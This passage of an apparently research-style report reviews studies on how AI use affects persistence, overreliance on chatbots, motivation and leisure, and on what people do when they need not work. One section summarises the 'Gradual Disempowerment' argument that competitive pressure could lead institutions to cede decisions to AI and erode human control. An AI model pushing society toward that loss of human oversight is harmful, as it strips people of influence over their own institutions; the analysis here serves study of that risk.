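| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The test and an attention check together removed 41 of the 163 people working alone (25%) and only 6 of the 191 with AI (3%).

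A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a quarter of the AI group would also have failed without help, about 42 of the 185 people left in it should have been dropped. If those 42 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the group solved about 74%, much the same as the people who never had AI. If the 42 also skipped half of the problems, that would account for the whole difference in skipping. These are extreme assumptions, but they mean the first experiment can't establish that AI did any harm.

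Experiment 2 fixed the problem by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before anyone had AI. The researchers then excluded similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The gap between the groups' solving rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a slight effect.

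In the reading experiment, both gaps were clear. The people who had used AI skipped 8% of the questions, and the others skipped almost none. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. This experiment is the best evidence that AI made people less persistent, and not only less practised, because five reading questions can't teach anybody much about reading. But it is the smallest of the three experiments.

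### People who asked for answers

At the end of Experiment 2, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or explanations, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

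People chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that getting answers is harmful or that getting hints is harmless. Somebody who wanted to finish quickly would be more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later. The three groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions at the start, which is some reassurance that they were similar. But three easy sums are a crude measure of ability, and an even worse measure of how hard somebody is willing to work on a difficult problem.

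The best reason for caution is that people who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Neither group used AI, so it can't easily explain the difference. People who ignored the chatbot were probably more able or more motivated than average. If so, those who asked it for answers were probably less able or less motivated than average, and would have done worse anyway. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints.

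### Bored by the next task

In other experiments, people reported how they felt when they went back to working without AI. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues with about 3,500 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without it. Among those who had used ChatGPT, intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%.

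The researchers attribute the boredom to people feeling less connected to work when they aren't fully in charge of it. A second piece of office writing may also seem duller straight after a quick one. Braun doesn't report whether the bored people worked less hard, and people can be bored and still finish a job properly. Someone who finds the next email tedious may also still look forward to other mental effort, such as a crossword.

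Research on students often suggests the opposite. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* (2026) cites reviews in which generative AI tends to raise motivation, possibly because quick feedback makes students feel more capable. Both findings could be true, since a student may enjoy studying more with AI and less once the AI is gone. How people use AI also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) reports that giving people a passive role in the early, creative part of a job can make them less satisfied and their work worse.

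### Help that made men more ambitious

An experiment from before ChatGPT shows that help can also encourage people to take on harder work. In *Conveniently dependent or naively overconfident?*, Zhang, Xu and Palma (2019) paid everyone $10 to count how often a letter appeared in five lines of random letters. For about half of them, the computer made the irrelevant letters fainter, which cut the average time from 64 seconds to 20.

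They then faced 17 choices between two versions of a second task. One had 16 questions and the other had 24, and each right answer was worth $1. The longer version always came with hints on eight questions. The shorter one came with hints on all 16 in the first choice and one fewer in each choice after that, down to none. Someone who switched to the longer version early gave up a lot of help for the chance to earn more. To stop people from always choosing the longer version and guessing, the experimenters paid nothing to anyone who got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

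Among the 160 people analysed, earlier help made no overall difference. Those who had received it switched at row 8.2 on average, and the others at row 8.7. But men who had received help switched earlier than other men (6.8 versus 9.5), while women who had received it switched later than other women (9.4 versus 8.0). The difference among women could easily have been due to chance, but the difference between the sexes was clear. The men had also become more confident than the women about how they ranked, though they did no better.

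Zhang and colleagues had predicted a difference between men and women from earlier research, but each of the four groups had only 36 to 46 people, so the experiment needs repeating. The hints left people to do the counting themselves, whereas Liu's chatbot could solve the whole problem. Still, the experiment suggests that help can change what people believe about themselves without making them lazier. Some may mistake the computer's contribution for their own ability and take on too much.

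A newer trial tests the question more directly. People do easy or hard tasks with or without an AI adviser, then choose between a basic task and a longer or harder one at different rates of pay. The researchers planned to recruit 100 business students and at least 800 other people, but they don't appear to have published results yet.

### Why people gave up sooner

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people persisted less. First, after seeing a chatbot solve problems in seconds, people expect problems to take seconds, so a minute of working alone feels like more effort than it did before. Second, people who don't work alone never find out what they can do, so they give up on problems they could have solved. But not knowing what they can do can also make people take on more, as with the men in the experiment with hints.

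Lost practice is a simpler explanation, at least for the fractions. The people without AI had just done 11 or 12 problems by hand. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the earlier part, so anyone who had worked it out a few minutes before had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. Practice also makes problems easier, so the lack of it could explain some of the skipping.

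People may also have been annoyed at losing the chatbot. They knew from the start that it wouldn't be available for every problem, but it disappeared without further warning. In the second and third experiments, people without AI also lost something from the screen, but only a panel of worked examples they had already seen, or general tips. These were much less useful than a chatbot that could answer every problem.

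Or their taste for effort may have changed, as the theory of learned industriousness predicts. Clay's experiments suggest that 15 minutes can be enough to shift people's choices a little. But Liu's experiments don't test the theory well, because everyone got the same pay however much they worked. The only reward for using the chatbot was a correct answer, and it isn't clear how much people cared about that.

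These explanations predict different things about what would happen later:

| Explanation | A week later, on an unrelated task | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reference point | Little or no effect | A spell of working alone |
| Lost practice | No effect | The same amount of practice |
| Annoyance at losing AI | No effect | Letting people decide when to stop using it |
| Changed taste for effort | People still choose easier work | Repeated rewards for effort |

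Lost practice probably explains much of the difference in solving fractions. It can't easily explain why people skipped reading questions, so AI probably did reduce their willingness to work, at least for a few minutes. The cause seems more likely to be a changed reference point or annoyance than a changed taste for effort, because people had only minutes with the chatbot after a lifetime of learning when effort is worthwhile. But a changed reference point could greatly affect somebody who uses AI every day and never goes without it for long enough to readjust. That person would keep finding unaided work unusually slow and returning to AI, much like the people who kept using a chatbot for easy sums because they had started with it.

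### What a study over months would need to show

A longer study would have to assign people at random, because those who choose to use AI a lot may already like effort less. Keeping people away from AI for six months would be difficult, but researchers could give some school classes an AI tutor that provides answers on request and others one that gives only hints. Comparing these classes would measure the effect of getting answers, not of using AI in general. Classes that used calculators tended to improve at maths, so AI tutors may not be harmful either, and a third group without one would help to show whether they are.

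The most informative test would take place at least a week after people last used the tutor, on a kind of task it had never helped with. As in Clay's experiments, they would choose how hard a task to do, with no marks or money at stake. By then any annoyance should have passed, but a changed taste for effort should still show. The researchers would also need to measure this preference at the start and several times along the way. If AI gradually wears down a taste for effort, the gap should keep growing. If it only changes what people are used to, the gap should level off early and close soon after they stop using it.

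The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. An effect as large as the one in Clay's online experiments (0.22) would take about 325 people in each group. The difference in skipping in Liu's second experiment was only 0.10, which would take about 1,570, or more than five times as many as that experiment had. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals would raise these numbers further, because pupils in the same class tend to resemble each other. Dropouts would also matter, since the people who leave a tedious study early may be the ones whose willingness to make an effort has fallen most.

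Even a well-run test of this kind would use tasks that researchers had chosen, and somebody might well skip a page of fractions for a researcher but spend two hours on a chess problem at home. Researchers could also ask people to keep a diary of their evenings, to see whether those who had spent six months getting answers from AI still did puzzles, practised instruments or read difficult books.

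## Does pressure to perform make people delegate more or less?

The people who skipped fraction problems after losing their chatbot had no money or marks at stake. Students and employees usually face consequences, and it isn't obvious whether these make them delegate more or less. A student with three essays due on Friday may have AI write one of them, but may also check an AI system's answer more carefully if a mistake would lose them marks.

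External pressure can be divided into three kinds. A shortage of time makes slow, careful thinking harder. A reward for accuracy gives people more reason to avoid errors, including errors that come from AI. Competition with people who use AI raises the standard that somebody working without it has to meet. Experimenters have tested how time limits and rewards affect AI use, but claims about competition rest mostly on argument and on what people say about their work.

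### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using seven reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

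Participants with AI could consult a chatbot about each puzzle as much as they liked and didn't have to follow its advice. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short, confident explanation either way.

In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They solved 71% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people without a chatbot. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

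Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%.

The 73% leaves out the puzzles that people did without asking the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles it would get wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles it would get wrong. That answer was also the one people tend to think of anyway, so someone who had already thought of "10 cents" and then saw the same answer from the chatbot hadn't surrendered much. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of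 the harm, which is about one extra mistake for every seven puzzles.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave then tested two kinds of pressure. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

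| | No time limit | 30 seconds | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 75% | 72% | 80% | 58% |
| Solved without a chatbot | 47% | 33% | 42% | 64% |
| Solved with a chatbot available | 52% | 39% | 50% | 63% |

In Shaw and Nave's study, people with the time limit consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without it, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to make people rely on the chatbot more. The main difference was that people with the limit solved fewer puzzles, with or without the chatbot's help.

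One likely reason is that asking a chatbot also takes time, as it did for the crowdworkers with their easy sums. Someone with 30 seconds may not have time to think carefully or to ask a chatbot. But AI can save time for a student with an essay due tomorrow, because it can write several pages faster than the student can plan them.

The time limit did make it harder to recover from bad advice. Among people who had received a wrong answer, the share who rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves fell by about 12 percentage points to 6%. The share who rejected it but still failed rose by about 8 points to 14%. Some people under time pressure evidently doubted the chatbot's answer but couldn't work out the right one. Shaw and Nave estimate that the limit tripled the odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it, but this is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

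### Paying people to be right

Pay and feedback had a larger effect. People who received both rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't become suspicious of everything it said.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the money. People who learn that their last answer was wrong have reason to distrust both the chatbot and their own first thoughts, even if nobody is paying them.

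*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of paying people without giving them feedback. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer. Some could consult an AI system that was nearly always wrong. In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and saying "I don't know" cost nothing.

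Paying people for accuracy reduced the average number of questions on which they consulted AI from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. In a second experiment, which reminded people of the payment at every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53. People with AI also gave more right answers when they were paid (17% versus 10% in one experiment, and 16% versus 11% in the other). A reward for accuracy can therefore make people delegate less even if they never find out that the AI was wrong. But the reductions were only 9% and 14%, and people still consulted AI on most questions.

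Paid participants would have earned more without the AI system. In the experiment with reminders, those who had AI got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got the other 76% wrong. They gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they lost about 36 cents on average over six questions. Paid participants without AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing about 3 cents. People couldn't know how unreliable the system was, so consulting it wasn't foolish. But once they had an answer in front of them, they admitted ignorance strikingly rarely, even though a wrong answer cost them money.

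Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their ability to. They add that the payments in their study were small, and that larger sums or a threat to reputation might have had more effect.

Both teams tested AI that was wrong much more often than a good current system would be on most questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried newer models on the film questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. If a system is reliable, a reward for accuracy gives people a reason to delegate more. This fits the model of doing, delegating or dropping a task, in which higher stakes favour whoever does the task better. Even an accountant who is penalised for every error has little reason to check software that hasn't made a mistake in ten years. Pressure to be accurate can therefore keep people thinking,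 but probably only while they have reason to doubt the AI.

### Who kept thinking

People who enjoy thinking were better at resisting bad advice. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and found that when the chatbot was wrong, someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had less than half the odds (odds ratio 0.46) of adopting its answer instead of correcting it. Yu found no clear link between this trait and AI use in a study of small chores. The results may differ because Shaw and Nave's puzzles offer more than chores do to someone who likes to think.

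The trait was less consistently linked to whether people consulted the chatbot at all. Those who scored higher consulted it less in the first experiment, but the link wasn't clear in the second. Trust in AI and scores on a short intelligence test were also more strongly associated with how people handled wrong answers. People filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles, so working hard on the puzzles may have led some to describe themselves as fonder of thinking.

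In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. These 170 solved 51.5% of the puzzles without a time limit and only 34% with one, so some people went on thinking for themselves even when they did badly at it.

### Stress

Exams and deadlines also cause stress, which might make people avoid effort even when they have enough time. In *Acute Psychosocial Stress Increases Cognitive-Effort Avoidance* (2021), Bogdanov, Nitschke and colleagues tested 40 young adults on two days, one under stress and one not. The stressful day began with a five-minute presentation to three impassive judges, followed by mental arithmetic in front of them, according to Reinhart's *Stress and cognitive-effort avoidance* (2025).

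On both days, participants then did a demand selection task much like the one with two decks of cards. They chose the easier option more often on the stressful day, but did the tasks just as well. Because Bogdanov and colleagues tested the same people on both days, the result can't be due to one group disliking effort more. Ross Otto, the senior author, says in McGill University's *Stress affects our motivation* (2021) that stress increased people's "unwillingness to invest effort".

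If stress has the same effect outside the laboratory, a worried student would be more likely to delegate an essay than a calm one who was equally able to write it. This would support the view that people delegate because of their circumstances. But stress would lead people to delegate by making them dislike effort more, so the two explanations, circumstances and dislike of effort, may be less separate than they seem.

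The experiment was small and didn't involve AI. The researchers collected need for cognition scores, but Reinhart notes that their paper didn't use them, so it doesn't show whether people who enjoy thinking are less affected by stress. And stress doesn't always reduce effort. *Acute stress promotes effort mobilization for safety-related goals* reports that stressed people became more willing to make a physical effort to avoid a threat, but not to earn a reward. If mental effort works the same way, a student who is terrified of failing might study harder.

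### What students say

Students often say they use AI to save time. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (2025) by HEPI, a British think tank, 51% of undergraduates said they used it to save time and 50% to improve the quality of their work. These were still the main reasons a year later, according to Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026). HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that 94% of British undergraduates were by then using generative AI to help with assessed work. Large majorities of the American students who use AI at least monthly told Gallup that saving time on assignments and getting better grades were important reasons for using it.

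Wanting better grades is a response to external pressure, but wanting to save time might not be. A student may want to save time because they have a job and two other deadlines, or because they would rather watch television. A survey by Packback, a company that sells software to colleges, distinguishes these reasons a little better. Among students who used AI as a shortcut, 46% gave lack of time as a reason, 43% said they didn't know enough about the topic, and 42% said they weren't interested in it. Lack of time and lack of interest were therefore about equally common, and many students must have had more than one reason.

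Students blame pressure more when they explain cheating. The news site Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,047 students, according to Academica's *Inside Higher Ed survey outlines student opinions on AI*. SSB Crack News' *Inside Higher Ed Survey Reveals Student Perspectives on Generative AI* (2025) reports that the students most often attributed academic dishonesty involving AI to pressure to perform (37%) or lack of time (27%). But they were largely guessing at other students' motives.

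Employees also emphasise saving time, as the workers in Shao's survey did. Their answers don't show whether they wanted to save time for their own reasons or because a manager expected more output. These surveys also can't show what people would do without pressure, because they cover coursework and jobs, where someone is nearly always waiting for a result.

### When the rewards stop

Even if pressure is the main reason people delegate, they might not go back to thinking for themselves when it ends. Years of working for grades or wages may have reduced their interest in the work itself, an effect economists call motivation crowding.

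The psychologist Edward Deci published the best-known experiment on this in 1971. He had 24 students build shapes from the pieces of a Soma puzzle in three sessions. In the second session only, he paid half of them $1 for each shape they completed. During every session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes and told the students they could do as they liked. They could read magazines instead of working on the puzzle, so Deci used the time they spent on it to measure their intrinsic motivation.

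The students he paid spent an average of 248 seconds of their free time on the puzzle in the first session, 314 in the second and 199 in the third, when the pay had stopped. Those he didn't pay spent 214, 206 and 242 seconds. Between the first and third sessions, this measure of interest fell by about 50 seconds among the paid students and rose by 28 among the unpaid. But with only 12 people in each group, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

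In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments of this kind. Expected rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity, whether the reward was for taking part (d = −0.40), for finishing (−0.36) or for doing well (−0.28). An effect of −0.28 means there is about a 42% chance that a random person who had been rewarded would spend longer on the activity than a random person who hadn't, compared with 50% if the reward had no effect. Praise increased later interest (0.33). Deci and colleagues argue that people lose interest when a reward makes them feel controlled, and gain it when feedback makes them feel competent.

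Judy Cameron and David Pierce disputed the claim that rewards are generally harmful. Their 1994 meta-analysis of 96 experiments found no overall loss of intrinsic motivation, and a loss only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task, however well they did it. Deci and colleagues replied that the analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had no interest to lose. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analysed the two kinds of task separately. They found that rewards increased people's interest in dull tasks, and that rewards for meeting a demanding standard did no harm even on interesting ones.

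Both sides find that praise helps, and that paying people just for doing something they enjoy tends to make them do less of it afterwards. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing well, such as grades and bonuses. Eisenberger took Cameron's side, which fits his theory of learned industriousness.

An office worker who always found writing reports dull may have had no interest in it for pay to reduce. The worker will stop writing reports when the wages stop, but will be no less interested in crosswords than before. Someone who loved history and became a professional historian has more interest to lose. A fixed salary is largely a reward for doing the job at all, and both sides think such rewards can reduce interest in enjoyable work. But a historian whose best books brought praise and promotion may have come to like hard research even more.

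These experiments usually measured free time soon after the rewards had stopped, so they are weak evidence about the effect of 30 years of wages. Interest might recover after a few months of doing something for its own sake. If it doesn't, people who delegated their work under pressure may stop doing that kind of thinking altogether when the pressure lifts.

### Would people keep control if they didn't have to compete?

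Competition differs from the other pressures because people can feel it even if nobody gives them a deadline or a mark. If rivals use AI to produce twice as much, somebody who refuses to use it may lose customers or a job. Some of the mathematicians quoted earlier felt this pressure strongly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to whole societies. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and thought. A company needs staff and customers, for example, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers.

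As AI improves, companies that let it make decisions about investments or supplies would gain an advantage over those that insist on close human oversight. The cautious companies would then have to follow or go out of business. Countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. People could gradually lose influence over both, without any AI system trying to seize power or anyone wanting this outcome.

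Competition could also affect how much people learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect that when a task looks likely to be automated, companies and individuals will invest less in the skills it requires, even before AI can do it. A student who expects AI to do all translation in five years has less reason to study translation now. That would leave fewer good human translators and more reason to use AI.

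If competition were the only cause, removing it would let people keep control. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe reasons to use AI that have nothing to do with rivals. AI can offer patience, affection and personal advice that many people can't get from others, and officials may use it because it makes administration cheaper and more predictable. A simple rule shows why this matters. Somebody hands over a decision if

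s + g > v,

where s is the trouble that AI saves, g is the advantage of keeping up with competitors, and v is the value of making the decision oneself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager values choosing new staff personally at 5. If AI saves trouble worth 2 and keeping up with competitors is worth 4, the total of 6 is enough for the manager to hand over the decision. Without competition, only the 2 remains, so the manager takes the decision back. But if AI saves trouble worth 6, the manager hands over the decision with or without competition.

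People use AI for convenience even when they have no competitors. The crowdworkers who asked a chatbot to add 27 and 56 weren't trying to beat anyone, and neither are most people who use ChatGPT in their own time. But these are mostly small matters, and people give up little by delegating them. People may value the decisions involved in running a company or a country much more, so competition could still be the main reason they hand those over.

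Removing competition would therefore probably stop some delegation but not all of it. The mathematician who feels forced to use AI would welcome a rule against it, but the one who gave up long technical proofs after seeing AI find a shorter one might ignore it. AtCoder can ban AI from a programming contest because it sets the rules for every contestant, but no organisation has that power over the world economy. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from AI would spend money to influence the governments that might restrict it.

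They also describe a pressure to use AI that would remain even if nobody had to earn a living. If most conversation, news and entertainment went through AI systems, someone who avoided those systems would miss out on much of social life and might lose touch with friends.

The argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If progress stalled before AI made better decisions than experienced managers, companies that kept those managers would have the advantage.

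Institutions would also still have to compete, even if individuals didn't. Suppose a government paid everyone enough to live on. A former investment manager could study economics for pleasure and analyse companies by hand, with no need to beat the market. But the manager's old fund would still have rivals, and therefore reason to leave its decisions to AI.

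## What do people do with their minds when they need not earn a living?

An investment manager who no longer has to beat the market may study economics for pleasure or watch television. Writers have speculated about this choice for at least a century. Some people already face a version of it, because they have retired, won a lottery or received a regular income from researchers.

### Keynes, Danaher and Bostrom

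The economist John Maynard Keynes thought most people would face this question by about 2030. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, and that working fifteen hours a week would satisfy most people's need for something to do. Their "permanent problem" would be how to fill the rest of their time. He dreaded the change because people had learned to strive and not to enjoy, and because he thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed to use their free time well. Still, he expected everyone else to do better with practice.

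The weakest premise is that people who can afford to work much less will do so. Keynes himself noted that some needs come from wanting to be better off than one's neighbours, and that these may never be satisfied. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about work "far off the mark". He may still have been right about leisure, since few people of working age have had enough of it to test his view.

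In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues for a retreat from work into virtual worlds and games, according to the Dublin Review of Books. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) gives a shorter version of the argument. He argues that jobs restrict people's freedom and occupy their minds even in the evenings, so people should be glad to lose them. But he expects that machines will also take over science and charity, which give many people a sense of purpose. Games would remain, in Suits's sense of unnecessary obstacles that people freely choose. People could master them as a furniture maker masters wood, but without having to please customers.

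People who stop working seem unlikely to take up anything so demanding. Danaher replies that in every basic-income experiment so far, people given unconditional money have invested in themselves and their families rather than becoming idle. He also argues that idleness can be a good way to live, so his case for giving up work doesn't depend on people using their minds much.

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, imagines a more extreme future in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody's effort serves any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that even exercise and study would serve none, because tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept and AI could edit knowledge straight into their brains. Chess players would not need to practise either, because AI could give them the skill.

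Bostrom suggests that even if machines take over more than paid work, people could still enjoy beauty, love what is good and pursue "artificial purpose", his term for taking on challenges that AI designs for them. His weakest premise is that people will care about a purpose they know to be artificial. Chess players care about an arbitrary goal, but they also have human opponents and have earned their skill. For the nearer future, when machines have taken over only paid work, Bostrom recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, conversation and the arts. The evidence below bears on this nearer future, since nobody has lived in the more distant one.

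### Where the hours go

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which recorded the fall in reading, reports 2025 results from about 6,100 people. Its tables don't list retired people separately. The closest group is people aged 75 and over, who averaged 16 minutes of work a day. Those aged 65 to 74 averaged more than an hour because some still have jobs.

| Minutes per day | Full-time workers | Not employed, any age | Aged 65 to 74 | Aged 75 and over |
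|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leisure and sport | 239 | 400 | 414 | 443 |
| Watching television | 115 | 214 | 252 | 266 |
| Reading | 10 | 24 | 28 | 37 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 28 | 46 | 26 | 29 |
| Relaxing and thinking | 17 | 28 | 29 | 39 |
| Socialising | 32 | 39 | 33 | 34 |
| Sport and exercise | 17 | 23 | 20 | 16 |

People aged 75 and over had 204 more minutes of leisure a day than full-time workers, and television accounted for about three quarters of the difference. They also read for nearly four times as long as the workers, who read for only ten minutes a day. They spent hardly any more time on games and computers.

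People aged 65 and over spent an average of 16 minutes a day on games, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). That was twice as long as people aged 55 to 64 spent, but far short of the life of games that Danaher describes. People aged 65 to 74 averaged about two minutes a day on education, including classes taken for personal interest, which was no more than people aged 45 to 54. The education figure misses much of what people teach themselves, because learning history from library books, for example, would count as reading.

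Older people differ from workers in more than their free time. They may have poorer health, less energy or fewer living friends, and they grew up with television but not video games. Comparing people of similar age is fairer. In 2005, people aged 65 and over without jobs had 2.4 more hours of leisure a day than those with jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Leisure time and older Americans* (2007). Just over half of that extra time (1.3 hours) went to watching television, and about a fifth (half an hour) went to reading. Even this comparison isn't perfect, since poor health may have both stopped some people from working and led them to watch more television.

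None of these categories measures mental effort. Somebody who tries to answer the questions while watching a quiz show may think harder than somebody leafing through a magazine, and the survey puts relaxing and thinking in one category. It also records only the main activity at a time. Some demanding pursuits, such as planning a garden or repairing a car, count as household activities rather than leisure, alongside chores such as washing up. People aged 65 to 74 spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, compared with 2.0 hours among those aged 35 to 44.

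The figures suggest that most people who stop work don't fill the time with demanding hobbies, but they don't show that retired people avoid effort. Many may have wanted a rest after 40 years of work, and someone who watches four hours of television can still spend an hour on a crossword.

### Does retirement dull the mind?

If people think less after they retire, their minds might become less sharp. This is hard to test, because people whose memory is failing may retire early. In that case, retired people would have worse memories even if retirement did them no harm.

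Rohwedder and Willis, in *Mental Retirement* (2010), tried to get round this problem by using differences in pension ages between countries. They had data from 2004 on older people in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Each person heard ten words and tried to recall them immediately and again a few minutes later, for a total score between 0 and 20. Governments set pension ages for political and financial reasons, and probably not in response to how fast their citizens' memories fade. So if memory declines earlier in countries where people can draw a pension earlier, retirement may be the cause.

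In its simplest form, the method divides one difference by another:

effect of retirement = difference in average memory score / difference in share retired.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people in their early sixties have retired in one country and 20% in another, and that people in the first country recall one word fewer on average. Dividing that one word by the 0.5 difference in retirement rates gives an estimated effect of two words fewer per retired person. Rohwedder and Willis used a fuller version of this method. They first used whether each person had reached their country's pension ages to predict whether that person had retired, and then related the prediction to memory.

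*Mental Retirement* estimates that retirement lowers recall scores by 4.7 points, nearly half the average score of just under 10. It offers two explanations. Retired people may have less to stimulate them from day to day. Workers who expect to retire soon may also make less effort before they leave, because they have less reason to keep their minds active on the job. Somebody who will retire at 58, for instance, gains little by mastering a new computer system at 56.

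A loss that large is hard to believe, and later work gives good reason to doubt it. The method assumes that countries with different pension ages don't differ in other ways that affect memory. In 2013 Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello showed that pension ages were also related to how long people had spent in school, and that differences in schooling explained a large part of the effect. In the invented example, if shorter schooling accounted for 0.8 words of the one-word gap, retirement would explain only 0.2 words, and its estimated effect would fall from two words to 0.4.

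In *Retirement and Cognitive Function*, Fonseca, Kapteyn and Zamarro (2016) reran several of the competing analyses on the same surveys. The estimated effect of retirement was usually much smaller when they controlled for fixed differences between countries. Their review also covers studies that found no significant effect on men, and others in which retirement seemed to help people from certain occupations. *The impact of retirement on age related cognitive decline*, another review, describes a study in which retirement was associated with memory scores about 10% lower, which it calls a small effect.

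The most recent large study, *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function* (Sato, Noguchi and Inoue, 2025), suggests the opposite. It followed people in 19 countries who had been working in 2014 or 2015. It too used pension ages, but also accounted for 60 other characteristics, including each person's earlier memory score. It estimated that retirement improved recall by 1.35 words (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.38). A simpler analysis that ignored pension ages found no difference.

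Sato and colleagues measured memory only a few years after people retired, so they may have caught a period of relief that later wears off. Nearly half of the people in the original surveys also missed at least one later round. But researchers have used much the same method on the same family of surveys and got opposite answers, so the safest conclusion is that retirement has no large, general effect on memory.

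A word-recall test also measures ability, not willingness to think. A retired engineer may remember fewer words than before and still spend every morning on chess problems. Researchers know much less about willingness, but the University of Michigan's *Willis finds those who stay on the job after age 60* offers a small clue. It reports that retired people said they were slightly more bored than when they had worked. Boredom might lead some of them back to mental work, since people in the experiments described earlier often chose it over doing nothing. But retired people can also watch television, which the participants in those experiments could not.

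### Lottery winners

Lottery winners, unlike retired people, can be any age. In a 2017 study, David Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Chance alone decided who got the money, so the winners weren't lazier or harder-working than the others to begin with.

Winners cut back on work only a little. For each million kronor they won (about $140,000), they earned roughly 11,000 kronor less a year before tax. Spread over 20 years, a million kronor would provide an extra 50,000 a year, ignoring interest, so the drop in earnings was equal to about a fifth of the extra income. Winners mostly worked somewhat shorter hours, and few stopped working. Their earnings fell soon after the win and didn't recover in the following years. The drop was similar for men and women and across ages and levels of education.

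If people worked only for the money and disliked every hour of it, we might expect lottery winners to respond more strongly. But most prizes weren't enough to live on for life, so winners still had reason to earn. They also lived among people who worked. Someone who quits at 40 may find their friends all busy until six, and a job provides company and standing as well as wages. If AI took over most jobs, the friends would be free too, and working would no longer be the norm. The lottery results may therefore underestimate how readily people would stop working.

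Cesarini and colleagues relied mainly on official records, which show what people earned but not how they spent their free time. In those records, a winner who stopped working Fridays to study astronomy looks the same as one who stopped to sleep. A later survey by some of the same researchers found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives over a decade after winning. This somewhat eases Keynes's fear of a general "nervous breakdown", although most of these winners had kept their jobs.

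### A thousand dollars a month

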